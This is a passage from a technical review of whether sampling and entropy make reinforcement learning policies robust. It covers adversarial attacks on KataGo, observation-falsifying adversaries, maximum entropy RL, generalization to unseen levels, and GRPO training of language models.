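In the "gift" attack, the victim needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The percentage for the vision transformer is high because that victim was trained only briefly. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, still won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 search steps, so the network's architecture doesn't explain the weakness.

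The defences did make attacks harder. The victim from the nine-round experiment usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. However, the extra training seems to have weakened this victim's ordinary play, because the KataGo network it started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 search steps.

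These results only partly support the third view, that robustness comes mainly from varied training. Training against a particular attack works well and takes fairly little compute, but it doesn't protect a victim against the next variation. The nine rounds also offered limited variety, because each adversary started from the previous one and all of them used rings that differed in details such as size and location. Human players can easily defend against all these variations by capturing the small group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only an equally strong copy of itself may never explore such positions.

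Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the victims to resist them. ResTNet, a concurrent project from 2024, combined convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

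The evidence from Go suggests that sampling is no substitute for correcting a misjudgement. It doesn't show how much sampling might add to a network that has been partly corrected, because none of the three defences changed how KataGo samples its moves.

### When an adversary changes what the agent observes

Randomness provably helps against a different kind of adversary, one that falsifies the agent's observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The true state is $s$, but the agent observes $\nu(s)$, which the adversary picks from a set of permitted alternatives. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, and the environment responds according to $s$. For example, someone might tamper with a car's location signal without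 moving the car.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three situations in a loop and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on from situation 1 earns 1 point, and so does staying in situation 2 or 3. All other moves earn nothing, and each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Without interference, an agent that always takes the right action scores 100 from any starting situation. An adversary that can show it any of the three situations reduces its score to 0 by making it take the wrong action every time.

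The table shows what happens under the worst possible falsification. The fourth policy is an addition to the researchers' example.

| Policy | Start in 1 | Start in 2 | Start in 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Any other deterministic policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

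The coin-tossing agent behaves the same way whatever it observes, so false observations can't affect it. Every deterministic policy does worse than the coin-tossing agent from at least one of the three starting points. The usual argument for a deterministic policy fails here because the adversary knows the policy and controls what the agent observes.

The benefit still depends on where the agent starts. If it is equally likely to start in each of the three situations, "always stay" averages 66.7 points, more than either random policy in the table. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no policy in this example is best from every starting point. An agent that always stays gets a perfect score from situations 2 and 3, and any change that improves its score from situation 1 lets the adversary lower its scores from the other two.

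Another of their theorems limits how much the adversary can cost a policy:

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's average return without interference, $\tilde V_\pi$ is its return under the worst falsification, and $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the adversary may show in situation $s$. The distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0 when the policy has the same action probabilities for two observations, and 1 when it never takes the same action for both. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rewards and the weight given to later ones. In the three-situation example, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.005.

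The theorem suggests making a policy respond similarly to similar observations, which doesn't require it to be random. A deterministic policy also has a distance of 0 if it takes the same action for every observation the adversary could substitute. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalized the policy during training for changing its action when an observation changes slightly. They applied this penalty to methods that sample actions and to deep Q-networks, which act greedily.

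In the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an ordinary deep Q-network scored 21, but it scored −21 when an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. A network trained with the penalty scored 21 with or without the attack, and the researchers could guarantee that no attack of that size would change any of its actions during the test games. Training on attacked images did not work as well. A network trained with attacks on half its frames scored 10.1 normally and −21 under attack.

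*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead alternates between training an agent and training an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations, much like the repeated rounds in Go.

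## Does entropy in training make a policy robust to changed conditions?

An agent rewarded for varied behaviour may learn several ways to do its task, some of which still work when conditions change, such as when it meets a new obstacle or has to carry a heavier load. Acting unpredictably does not in itself help with such changes.

### The maximum entropy objective

*Maximum entropy reinforcement learning* rewards the policy for entropy as well as for success at the task:

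$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient. An action's value includes the policy's entropy in later situations, so the agent favors actions that lead to situations where it can behave randomly without losing much reward. PPO's entropy bonus usually rewards randomness only in the current situation. The best-known maximum entropy algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which many robotics researchers use for continuous actions.

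The best policy is again a softmax with $\alpha$ as its temperature, but the actions' values now include future entropy. This gives each situation a *soft value*:

$$V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

Suppose a robot can go left, along a single route that earns 10 points, or right, to a junction where two routes earn 9.8 points each. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns to always go left. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the junction has a soft value of $9.8 + 0.5 \ln 2 \approx 10.15$, so going right is worth more. The agent then goes left in 43% of runs and takes each of the other routes in about 29%. On average, it earns 0.11 points less per run than an agent that always goes left. If something later blocks the left route, it still reaches the goal in 57% of runs, while the agent that always goes left never does.

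### An imagined adversary

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved formal versions of this intuition. In their model, an adversary who knows the policy chooses how conditions change, within a limited budget.

In their theorem about rewards, the adversary replaces the reward $r$ with another, $\tilde r$. For a single decision with a finite list of actions, the limit is

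$$\ln \sum_a \exp\left(r(a) - \tilde r(a)\right) \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget. The exponential makes a large cut to any one action's reward expensive. With $\alpha = 1$, the lowest average reward the adversary can force is

$$\min_{\tilde r}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r(a)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)] + H(\pi) - \epsilon$$

The right-hand side is the maximum entropy objective minus a constant, so the policy that maximizes that objective also has the best worst case. The same holds for tasks with many steps. Eysenbach and Levine leave out the constant because it doesn't change which policy is best. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis and keeps the constant.

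Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with two arms whose rewards are 2 and 1. The table shows their example worked out for a budget of $\ln 4$.

| Policy | Normal average | Worst case, first arm | Worst case, second arm | Worst-case average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the first arm | 2.00 | 0.61 | No upper limit | 0.61 |
| First arm 73% of the time | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
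| Each arm half the time | 1.50 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The policy in the second row is the best under the maximum entropy objective. The more often a policy chooses an arm, the more the adversary cuts that arm's reward, and against this policy the cuts make the two arms equally good. Heads and tails earn the same at the equilibrium of matching pennies for a similar reason.

The size of the benefit depends on the adversary's odd ability to raise rewards as well as lower them. To push the first arm down to 0.61, it has to raise the second arm's reward without limit. If it could only lower rewards, it could not push the first arm below 0.90, and the random policy's advantage would nearly disappear.

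The temperature determines what kind of adversary the policy resists. In Ashlag and colleagues' version, a temperature near zero corresponds to an adversary that can cut every reward by up to $\epsilon$, which no choice of actions can avoid. A very high temperature corresponds to an adversary that only has to keep its average cut below $\epsilon$, so it can concentrate the damage in a few places. With a fixed budget, a higher temperature therefore protects against more possible changes. Eysenbach and Levine found the opposite in an appendix, because they limit the sum of the exponentials, whereas Ashlag and colleagues limit the average.

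### Changes in how the environment responds

Obstacles and heavier loads change the environment's *dynamics*, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of what happens after each action. For changes of this kind, Eysenbach and Levine proved only a lower bound. Their adversary replaces $p$ with $\tilde p$ and pays for each change according to

$$\ln \sum_{a,\,s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s,a)}$$

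added up over the situations in a run and averaged over runs. The cost is high when a transition that was common in training becomes rare. The bound is

$$\min_{\tilde p}\, J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\tilde p, r) \ge \exp\left(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi; p, \bar r) + \ln T - \epsilon\right)$$

Again, they leave out the $-\epsilon$, but here the bound can fail without it. For example, in a one-step task where the reward is always 1 and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the left side is $1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$ under any dynamics, while the right side would be 2 if the training dynamics were deterministic.

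The bound also requires training on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a) + H[s' \mid s,a]$$

The original rewards must be positive because the objective takes their logarithm. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily, so two steps with rewards of 0.5 each are better than one with 0.99 and one with 0.01. The second term favours situations where the environment is random, and calculating it requires knowing the dynamics. A designer can ignore this term if the environment is equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that an agent trained on $r$ itself has no such guarantee for $r$.

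For a finite list of actions, they also proved that the budget is at least the policy's total entropy over a run:

$$\epsilon \ge T \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\right]$$

A policy with an average entropy of 0.5 over 100 steps therefore has a budget of at least 50. Raising the entropy coefficient makes the policy more random, which raises this minimum. Eysenbach and Levine emphasize that robustness appears only with relatively large coefficients.

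The minimum guarantees less than it seems to, because even leaving the dynamics unchanged uses some of the budget. In a deterministic environment with four actions, this uses $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per step, which is also the highest entropy the policy could have, so the inequality alone doesn't show that the budget covers any noticeable change.

Ashlag and colleagues proved that entropy can't make a policy fully robust to changed conditions. If every action always gives the same reward, no change in the dynamics affects the return, but an entropy bonus still changes the objective. A bonus that ignores the rewards therefore can't equal the loss from the worst change in dynamics. They also proved that entropy can make the average over the worst few percent of runs arbitrarily worse, because it doesn't favour reliable routes over risky ones.

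### Obstacles, pegs and heavier robots

The dynamics theorem covers ordinary training only loosely, so the experiments matter more. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, using SAC with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. They also ran the same code with a coefficient of 0.00001, which is practically ordinary reinforcement learning. They then placed an obstacle between the puck and the goal. The policy with the larger coefficient had learned many routes and often got the puck round the obstacle. The other policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle.

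A task in which the arm inserts a peg into a hole was closer to the theorem's conditions, because a search algorithm found the worst displacement of the hole for each policy. Both policies nearly always succeeded when the displacement was small. Only the maximum entropy policy still solved the task at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither solved it at larger displacements.

Eysenbach and Levine also changed the masses of simulated robots and compared SAC with two methods that aim for robustness by training the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. SAC with a large entropy coefficient did about as well or better. Giving the other two methods larger networks or more exploration made little difference, except that one of them became the best at controlling a much heavier Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot.

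Adding random noise to a finished deterministic policy is a simpler way to get variety. Eysenbach and Levine tested this on a navigation task with penalized regions to avoid, adding an L-shaped obstacle after training. The deterministic policy always hit the obstacle. With noise added, it could get past, but it also strayed into the penalized regions. The maximum entropy policy had learned during training where random actions would lose little reward. It kept its entropy low near the penalized regions and raised it later in the run, so it often avoided both the regions and the obstacle.

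The obstacle tests compared a sampled policy with a nearly deterministic one, so they don't show how many of the alternative routes would remain if the sampled policy were switched to taking the top action. In another test, the researchers moved the puck sideways after 20 steps. Only the policy with the largest coefficient withstood the larger displacements, as the theory would suggest.

Ashlag and colleagues ran a similar pushing test and got a less favourable result for policy entropy. They compared it with *state entropy*, which rewards the policy for spreading its visits over many situations. When a wall blocked the puck's usual path, policies trained with state entropy succeeded much more often than those trained with policy entropy. Ashlag and colleagues explain that random actions tend to produce small variations on one main route, and a large obstacle can block all of them. Policy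 entropy did slightly better in a grid world with small, scattered obstacles.

They trained with PPO and limited each method's entropy so that its normal performance fell by less than 5%. Their policies may therefore have had less entropy than Eysenbach and Levine's. State entropy takes many rollouts to estimate, and with only four per estimate, its advantage over policy entropy was no longer clear.

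### When only a few actions work

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, studied tasks that need precise actions. In their toy problem, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. The agent then picks another number from the same range. In the good state, the reward is 1 for numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 and −20 for all others. In the bad state, the reward is −1 for every number.

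The agent can always earn 1 by choosing a negative number and then zero. The maximum entropy objective with $\alpha = 1$ assigns different values to the two states. For continuous actions, choosing uniformly from an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, which is negative when $w$ is below 1.

| State | Reward with the best policy | Entropy | Soft value | Value of entering, with a discount of 0.99 |
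| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1 | $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ | −0.61 | −0.603 |
| Bad | −1 | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ | −0.31 | −0.304 |

The bad state scores higher under the maximum entropy objective because its extra entropy, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, exceeds the 2 points of reward it loses. All actions in the bad state are equally bad, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. An exact maximum entropy policy would still enter the good state 43% of the time. SAC uses a bell-shaped distribution that can't represent the two halves of the action range separately, and in the experiment it settled in the half that leads to the bad state. PPO learned the correct action.

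With these rewards, the trap disappears once the entropy coefficient falls below about 0.87. But Zhang, Chang and Gao show that for any positive coefficient, there is a task whose penalty for the bad state creates the trap again.

Their main theorem inserts such traps into any task with continuous actions. They pick a situation and add an intermediate state before each situation that can follow it. In the intermediate state, a range of actions of width $w_1$ continues to the original next situation, and a range of width $w_2$ ends the run. If the two ranges have values $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the state's soft value is

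$$V = \alpha \ln\left(w_1 e^{Q_1/\alpha} + w_2 e^{Q_2/\alpha}\right)$$

Adjusting the widths and the final reward can give this any value. The soft values determine the softmax probabilities in the original situation, so Zhang, Chang and Gao can make the best maximum entropy policy follow any probabilities there without changing the best ordinary policy. If they do this in every situation, the best maximum entropy policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original task. More training can't help, because the wrong behaviour is optimal under the maximum entropy objective. But the theorem only shows that such tasks exist, not how common they are.

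Zhang, Chang and Gao then compared SAC with PPO on more realistic control problems, training each method five times. SAC did worse on three of these problems: keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path, and walking with a simulated four-legged robot. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor with simplified dynamics, but with realistic dynamics it always failed while PPO succeeded.

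To find out why, they trained a second network alongside SAC to estimate returns without entropy. At a point where the vehicle was about to leave the track, this network gave its highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back. SAC's own values were higher for actions that took the vehicle further away, because the states that followed allowed more random behaviour.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so Zhang, Chang and Gao also tested a variant of SAC that uses both networks. When the two networks' values for a situation differ too much, the variant, SAC-AdaEnt, updates the policy with the values that leave out entropy. The table gives average scores; higher is better.

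| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, coefficient fixed at 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, coefficient tuned automatically | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

The variant scored better on the vehicle and quadrotor, which supports the explanation, though the vehicle's scores varied a lot between runs. The researchers don't propose the variant as a practical method, because it is unrealistic to compare the two sets of values reliably when actions have many dimensions.

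### Where the two papers meet

Both papers describe an agent that gives up some return to reach situations where it can act more randomly. This helps if it can act randomly there because many actions lead to success, but hurts if it can do so because none of them works, as in the toy problem's bad state.

The papers also measured different things. Eysenbach and Levine changed the conditions after training, while Zhang, Chang and Gao tested policies in the conditions they had trained in. SAC's failure with the quadrotor therefore shows that training may never produce a working controller, not that entropy makes a working controller fragile.

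The tasks that favour entropy are pushing a puck, inserting a peg, and pressing a button whose box has moved. Zhang, Chang and Gao add three tasks in which SAC beat PPO without any change in conditions: Hopper, balancing a two-part arm (Acrobot), and getting round a wall (Obstacle2D). In Obstacle2D, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight towards the goal earned an immediate reward. Entropy helped SAC explore there, which isn't evidence of robustness.

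Peg insertion also requires precision, so precision alone doesn't distinguish the favourable tasks from the vehicle, quadrotor and four-legged robot tasks. An arm can vary its approach to the hole and still insert the peg precisely. If it misses, it may have time to try again, whereas a quadrotor that loses too much height may not recover.

### Choosing how much entropy to use

Many versions of SAC adjust the entropy coefficient automatically to keep the policy's entropy above a target. Eysenbach and Levine point out that this target also sets a minimum for the adversary's budget. But a single coefficient can't favour precision in one situation and variety in another, and automatic tuning didn't bring SAC up to PPO's level on Zhang, Chang and Gao's difficult tasks. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes a constraint on the entropy of whole trajectories. *DR-SAC* (2025) adds explicit protection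 against uncertain dynamics to SAC, so that robustness doesn't depend on the entropy bonus alone.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) combined entropy with large penalties for failure. The penalties make the policy avoid actions that lead to failure, so entropy mostly rewards having many safe actions left. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff, so the policy learns to keep its distance. In a small cliff-walking grid, raising the entropy coefficient made the policy's most likely route longer and further from the edge. SARSA made a similar detour because of its own random moves.

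The researchers tested the idea on a pendulum that earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees and failed if it passed 90 degrees. Its motor was too weak to hold it at 40 degrees. Policies trained with higher entropy coefficients kept the pendulum closer to upright. After training, the researchers always took each policy's most likely action and added random disturbances to it. The policies trained with more entropy withstood larger disturbances, although training had included no such disturbances. They were more robust because they had learned to keep the pendulum closer to upright, so they didn't need to sample actions at deployment.

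The same approach made Hopper more robust but slower, and in some cases Hopper learned to stand still. A high enough entropy coefficient overcomes any fixed penalty, so designers have to raise the penalty along with the coefficient. Ashlag and colleagues found that robustness in the pushing task stopped improving once the weight on state entropy was large enough. Designers often lower the entropy coefficient towards the end of training to make the final policy more precise, but Massiani and colleagues advise against this when robustness matters.

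## Does sampling help in situations absent from training?

A policy can also fail when only the situation is new, as in a maze with a different layout. If the policy's top action is wrong and leaves the agent in place, a greedy agent keeps repeating it, while a sampling agent eventually tries something else.

### How limited training hides part of the environment

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this problem in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the agent sees everything that affects what happens next. But after the agent trains on a limited number of examples, several environments may fit what it has seen, and in a new situation it can't tell which of them it is in.

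*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a thesis that includes this work, gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, the maps still show where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know for certain how to read them and will misread some. If it misreads more than 5% of them, looking through the windows is better.

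Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the evidence from training and $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability that the true environment is $M$, given that evidence. In the *epistemic POMDP* (a partially observable MDP whose hidden part is what the agent doesn't know), each run starts with a random draw of $M$ from these probabilities. $M$ then stays the same until the run ends. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent sees only $s$. A policy's score is its average return over the possible environments:

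$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

If the beliefs before training were sound, this equals the expected return in testing. The best policy generally needs memory, because each failed action is evidence about $M$. The best policy without memory may have to be random.

### The image-guessing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the run. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times. Rahme reports that they trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. They gave the network the result of every possible guess for every training picture, so a lack of exploration can't explain its mistakes.

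The trained network always makes the same guess for the same picture, so it is either right on the first guess or wrong on all 20. The researchers compared it with two alternatives. One used the network's first guess and, if that was wrong, guessed at random from then on. The other started with the most likely category and moved to the next most likely after each error. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both alternatives did better than the network on new ones.

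Under the rules of the game, the network loses 20 points when the first guess is wrong. The agent that switches to random guessing loses about 8.8 on average, and elimination loses 5 even if it ranks the remaining nine categories no better than chance. If the first guess were wrong for 10% of new pictures, the average losses over all pictures would be 2.0, 0.88 and 0.5 points.

However, neither alternative is an ordinary sampling policy, because both use the information that the first guess failed. The elimination agent also used a separately trained classifier, so its first guesses may have differed from the network's. The agent that switched to random guessing gives a cleaner comparison with the network because both made the same first guess.

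### How much randomness helps

A smaller example separates the effect of sampling from the effect of memory. Suppose there are two possible labels, believed to be correct with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each wrong guess loses 1 point, and each loss counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

An agent that always guesses the likelier label is wrong in 40% of cases. It then repeats the wrong guess forever, for a total penalty of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so its average penalty is 4. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time faces the same problem again after a wrong guess, so its average penalty $C$ satisfies $C = 0.5(1 + 0.9C)$, which gives about 0.91. An agent that guesses the likelier label first and switches if it is wrong makes at most one mistake, and its average penalty is 0.4. The best policy without memory guesses the likelier label 56% of the time, but its average penalty is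 0.89, only slightly lower than the coin-tossing agent's.

Sampling helps here because the agent gets more than one try. If the run ended after one guess, choosing the likelier label would be best, with a 40% chance of error against 50% for a coin flip. With these beliefs, flipping a coin for each guess does better than repeating the likelier label when the discount factor is above one third.

For the case with no discount and no limit on guesses, Rahme derives the best policy without memory:

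$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is a label, and $p$ is the agent's belief in that label. If a softmax at temperature 1 gives probabilities equal to the beliefs, this rule is equivalent to sampling at temperature 2.

Sampling in proportion to the beliefs is much worse. An agent that guesses the correct label with probability $p$ makes $1/p - 1$ wrong guesses on average. With $d$ labels, the overall average is

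$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{p_y} - 1\right) = d - 1$$

which is no better than guessing uniformly at random. The table shows the average number of wrong guesses with ten labels when the agent gives one label a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

| Rule | No limit on guesses | At most 20 guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess the likeliest label | Infinite | 1.8 |
| Guess uniformly at random | 9 | 7.9 |
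| Sample at temperature 1 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Sample at temperature 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Elimination | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a limit of 20, the temperature that was best without a limit does slightly worse than repeating the same guess. It loses more from extra errors on easy pictures than it gains on hard ones. The best temperature therefore depends on both how unsure the agent is and how long it can stay stuck. Elimination avoids this trade-off but requires memory.

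### An older result about hidden states

Randomness partly made up for missing information in the corridor whose squares looked alike. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studied agents that choose each action from their current observation alone. In one example, two states look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action is different in the two states.

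A deterministic agent without memory must always choose the same action. At best, it earns $R$ once and then loses $R$ at every later step. With $R = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, its total is $1 - 9 = -8$. An agent that chooses each action half the time averages 0. An agent that alternates between the actions scores 8 if it starts with the wrong action and 10 if it starts with the right one.

Singh and colleagues concluded that the best random policy without memory can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, since the gap grows with $R$. But the random policy can be arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the true state. Their agent lacked information because its sensors were limited, while Ghosh and colleagues' agent lacks it because its training was limited. In both cases, an agent that can remember what it has tried has less need to choose at random.

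### When randomness is in the wrong place

Adding randomness everywhere can fail badly, as Rahme's thesis proves with a tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each level. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and an agent that misses it starts again from the top. A deterministic policy without memory never reaches the goal in at least one of the two cases. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at the top and then keeps going in the same direction, so it succeeds on half its descents.

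Suppose the tree requires ten choices, and the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the nine later ones. Its chance of success per descent falls to about 19%, or to about 1 in 68,000 if the tree requires 100 choices. By the theorem, for any minimum entropy above zero that a policy must have in every situation, there are problems where its advantage over uniformly random play is a negligible share of the best policy's advantage.

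An entropy bonus can only help generalization so much, because it doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure of. In some guessing problems it happens to produce the square-root rule, but in the tree it also adds randomness to choices that should be certain.

Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is deterministic. In another example from the thesis, an agent is equally likely to be in either of two environments and has three actions. Waiting always earns 0. A second action earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other, and a third does the reverse. The best policy for each environment loses an average of 0.5 per step across the two, as does any random mixture of these policies. The agent should therefore always wait, even though waiting isn't the best action in either environment. Sampling from those two policies can't produce this behavior, because neither ever waits.

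### Randomness where policies disagree

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), is meant to make a policy random only where the training evidence is inconclusive. The agent can't list every environment that fits its training, so LEEP approximates the uncertainty about which one it is in by training several policies on different samples of the training levels. It draws each sample with replacement, so some levels repeat and others are left out. For example, 200 draws from 200 levels include about 127 different levels.

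LEEP then combines the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose three policies choose left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, while a fourth does the opposite. Averaging them would give left a probability of 0.7. LEEP gives each direction 0.5, so an action can remain likely even if only one policy favors it. If all four policies assign the same probabilities, LEEP leaves them unchanged.

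Each policy learns with PPO and is penalized for differing from the combined policy in the situations it encounters. The penalty makes the policies less likely to learn tricks that work only on their own levels. The researchers also had a theoretical reason to use it, having proved that the combined policy does well if each policy earns a high return on its own sample and a single policy can imitate them all closely.

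Rahme reports tests with four policies on four ProcGen games that earlier work had found hard to generalize in. Each game had 200 training levels, and the results average five runs. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO with an entropy bonus in maze, heist and dodgeball. In bigfish the two scored about the same, but LEEP's results varied less between runs. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels was smaller for LEEP in all four games.

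When PPO trained on only 50 maze levels, its return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Training several policies without the penalty improved on PPO but did not match LEEP. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the maximum also did worse than LEEP. These comparisons suggest that LEEP's success came partly from the penalty and from taking the maximum, not just from having several policies.

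The PPO agents also learned stochastic policies, so these results are evidence about where a policy should be random. They don't show how well either method's policies would do if they always took the top action.

### Sampled and greedy play on new levels

Keshari's 2026 experiments make that comparison for PPO. Sampling did far better than greedy selection in miner and somewhat worse in fruitbot. The table gives average scores on new levels for the other six games, along with the score from uniformly random play.

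| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |

Sampling was better in heist and coinrun, and greedy selection was better in bossfight in five of the six runs. The differences in the last three games were within the noise.

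The large difference in heist is weak evidence that the trained policy was good, because sampling did no better than random play. A level gives either 10 points or none, so sampling solved about 29% of new levels, greedy selection 5% and random play 32%. The policy's entropy was 95% of the maximum, so sampling from it was close to random play. A longer run with different training settings raised the score on training levels from 4.42 to 6.94, but the sampled score on new levels was still only 3.00. If PPO did similarly badly in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, LEEP may have needed only a low score to beat it in heist.

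Miner is better evidence that sampling can help, because the sampled policy scored five times as much as random play. The policy had learned something useful on new levels, but the agent lost that benefit when it always took the top action.

Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may keep repeating a failing route, just as the image-guessing agent repeated its wrong answer. Another possible cause is that ProcGen has 15 actions, many of which do the same thing. If three actions that move left have probabilities of 0.2 each and one that moves right has 0.4, a greedy agent moves right, even though the total probability of moving left is 0.6.

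To test this, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and then chose the group with the highest total. This changed the choice in 38% of steps in miner, 73% in heist and 61% in coinrun, but didn't improve the scores. In miner and heist, the scores stayed below those of random play. This result fits the explanation that the agent repeats failing routes, but doesn't prove it. The groups were also imperfect, because some actions have the same effect only in certain situations.

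Repeated failure could also explain why the better rule depends on the game. In miner and heist, an agent can get stuck in one part of a level while time runs out. In fruitbot, the robot keeps moving forward and has to steer through gaps in walls. It can't get stuck in the same way, but a random move at the wrong moment can send it into a wall. Keshari did not test this explanation, and the games differ in many other ways.

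## Sampling temperature when language models are trained by reinforcement

A language model's actions are tokens. Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer per question, and one of the most widely used training methods can't learn anything from identical answers, so training needs some sampling. It is harder to choose how much randomness to use and to keep the model from losing it as it learns.

### How a group of answers teaches the model

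In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running code on tests. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Yang and colleagues name two methods that dominate this kind of training, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and scores each one against the others. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, defines the advantage of answer $i$ as

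$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets this advantage in the policy-gradient update. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate one.

Suppose one of eight answers is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later model, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.875 and −0.125. Under either formula, the update makes the correct answer's tokens more likely.

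If the model decoded greedily, all eight answers would be the same and earn the same reward. Each reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the rewards, whether the answer was right or wrong. Learning stopped for the same reason in the two-armed example, when a greedy agent used its only observed reward as the baseline.

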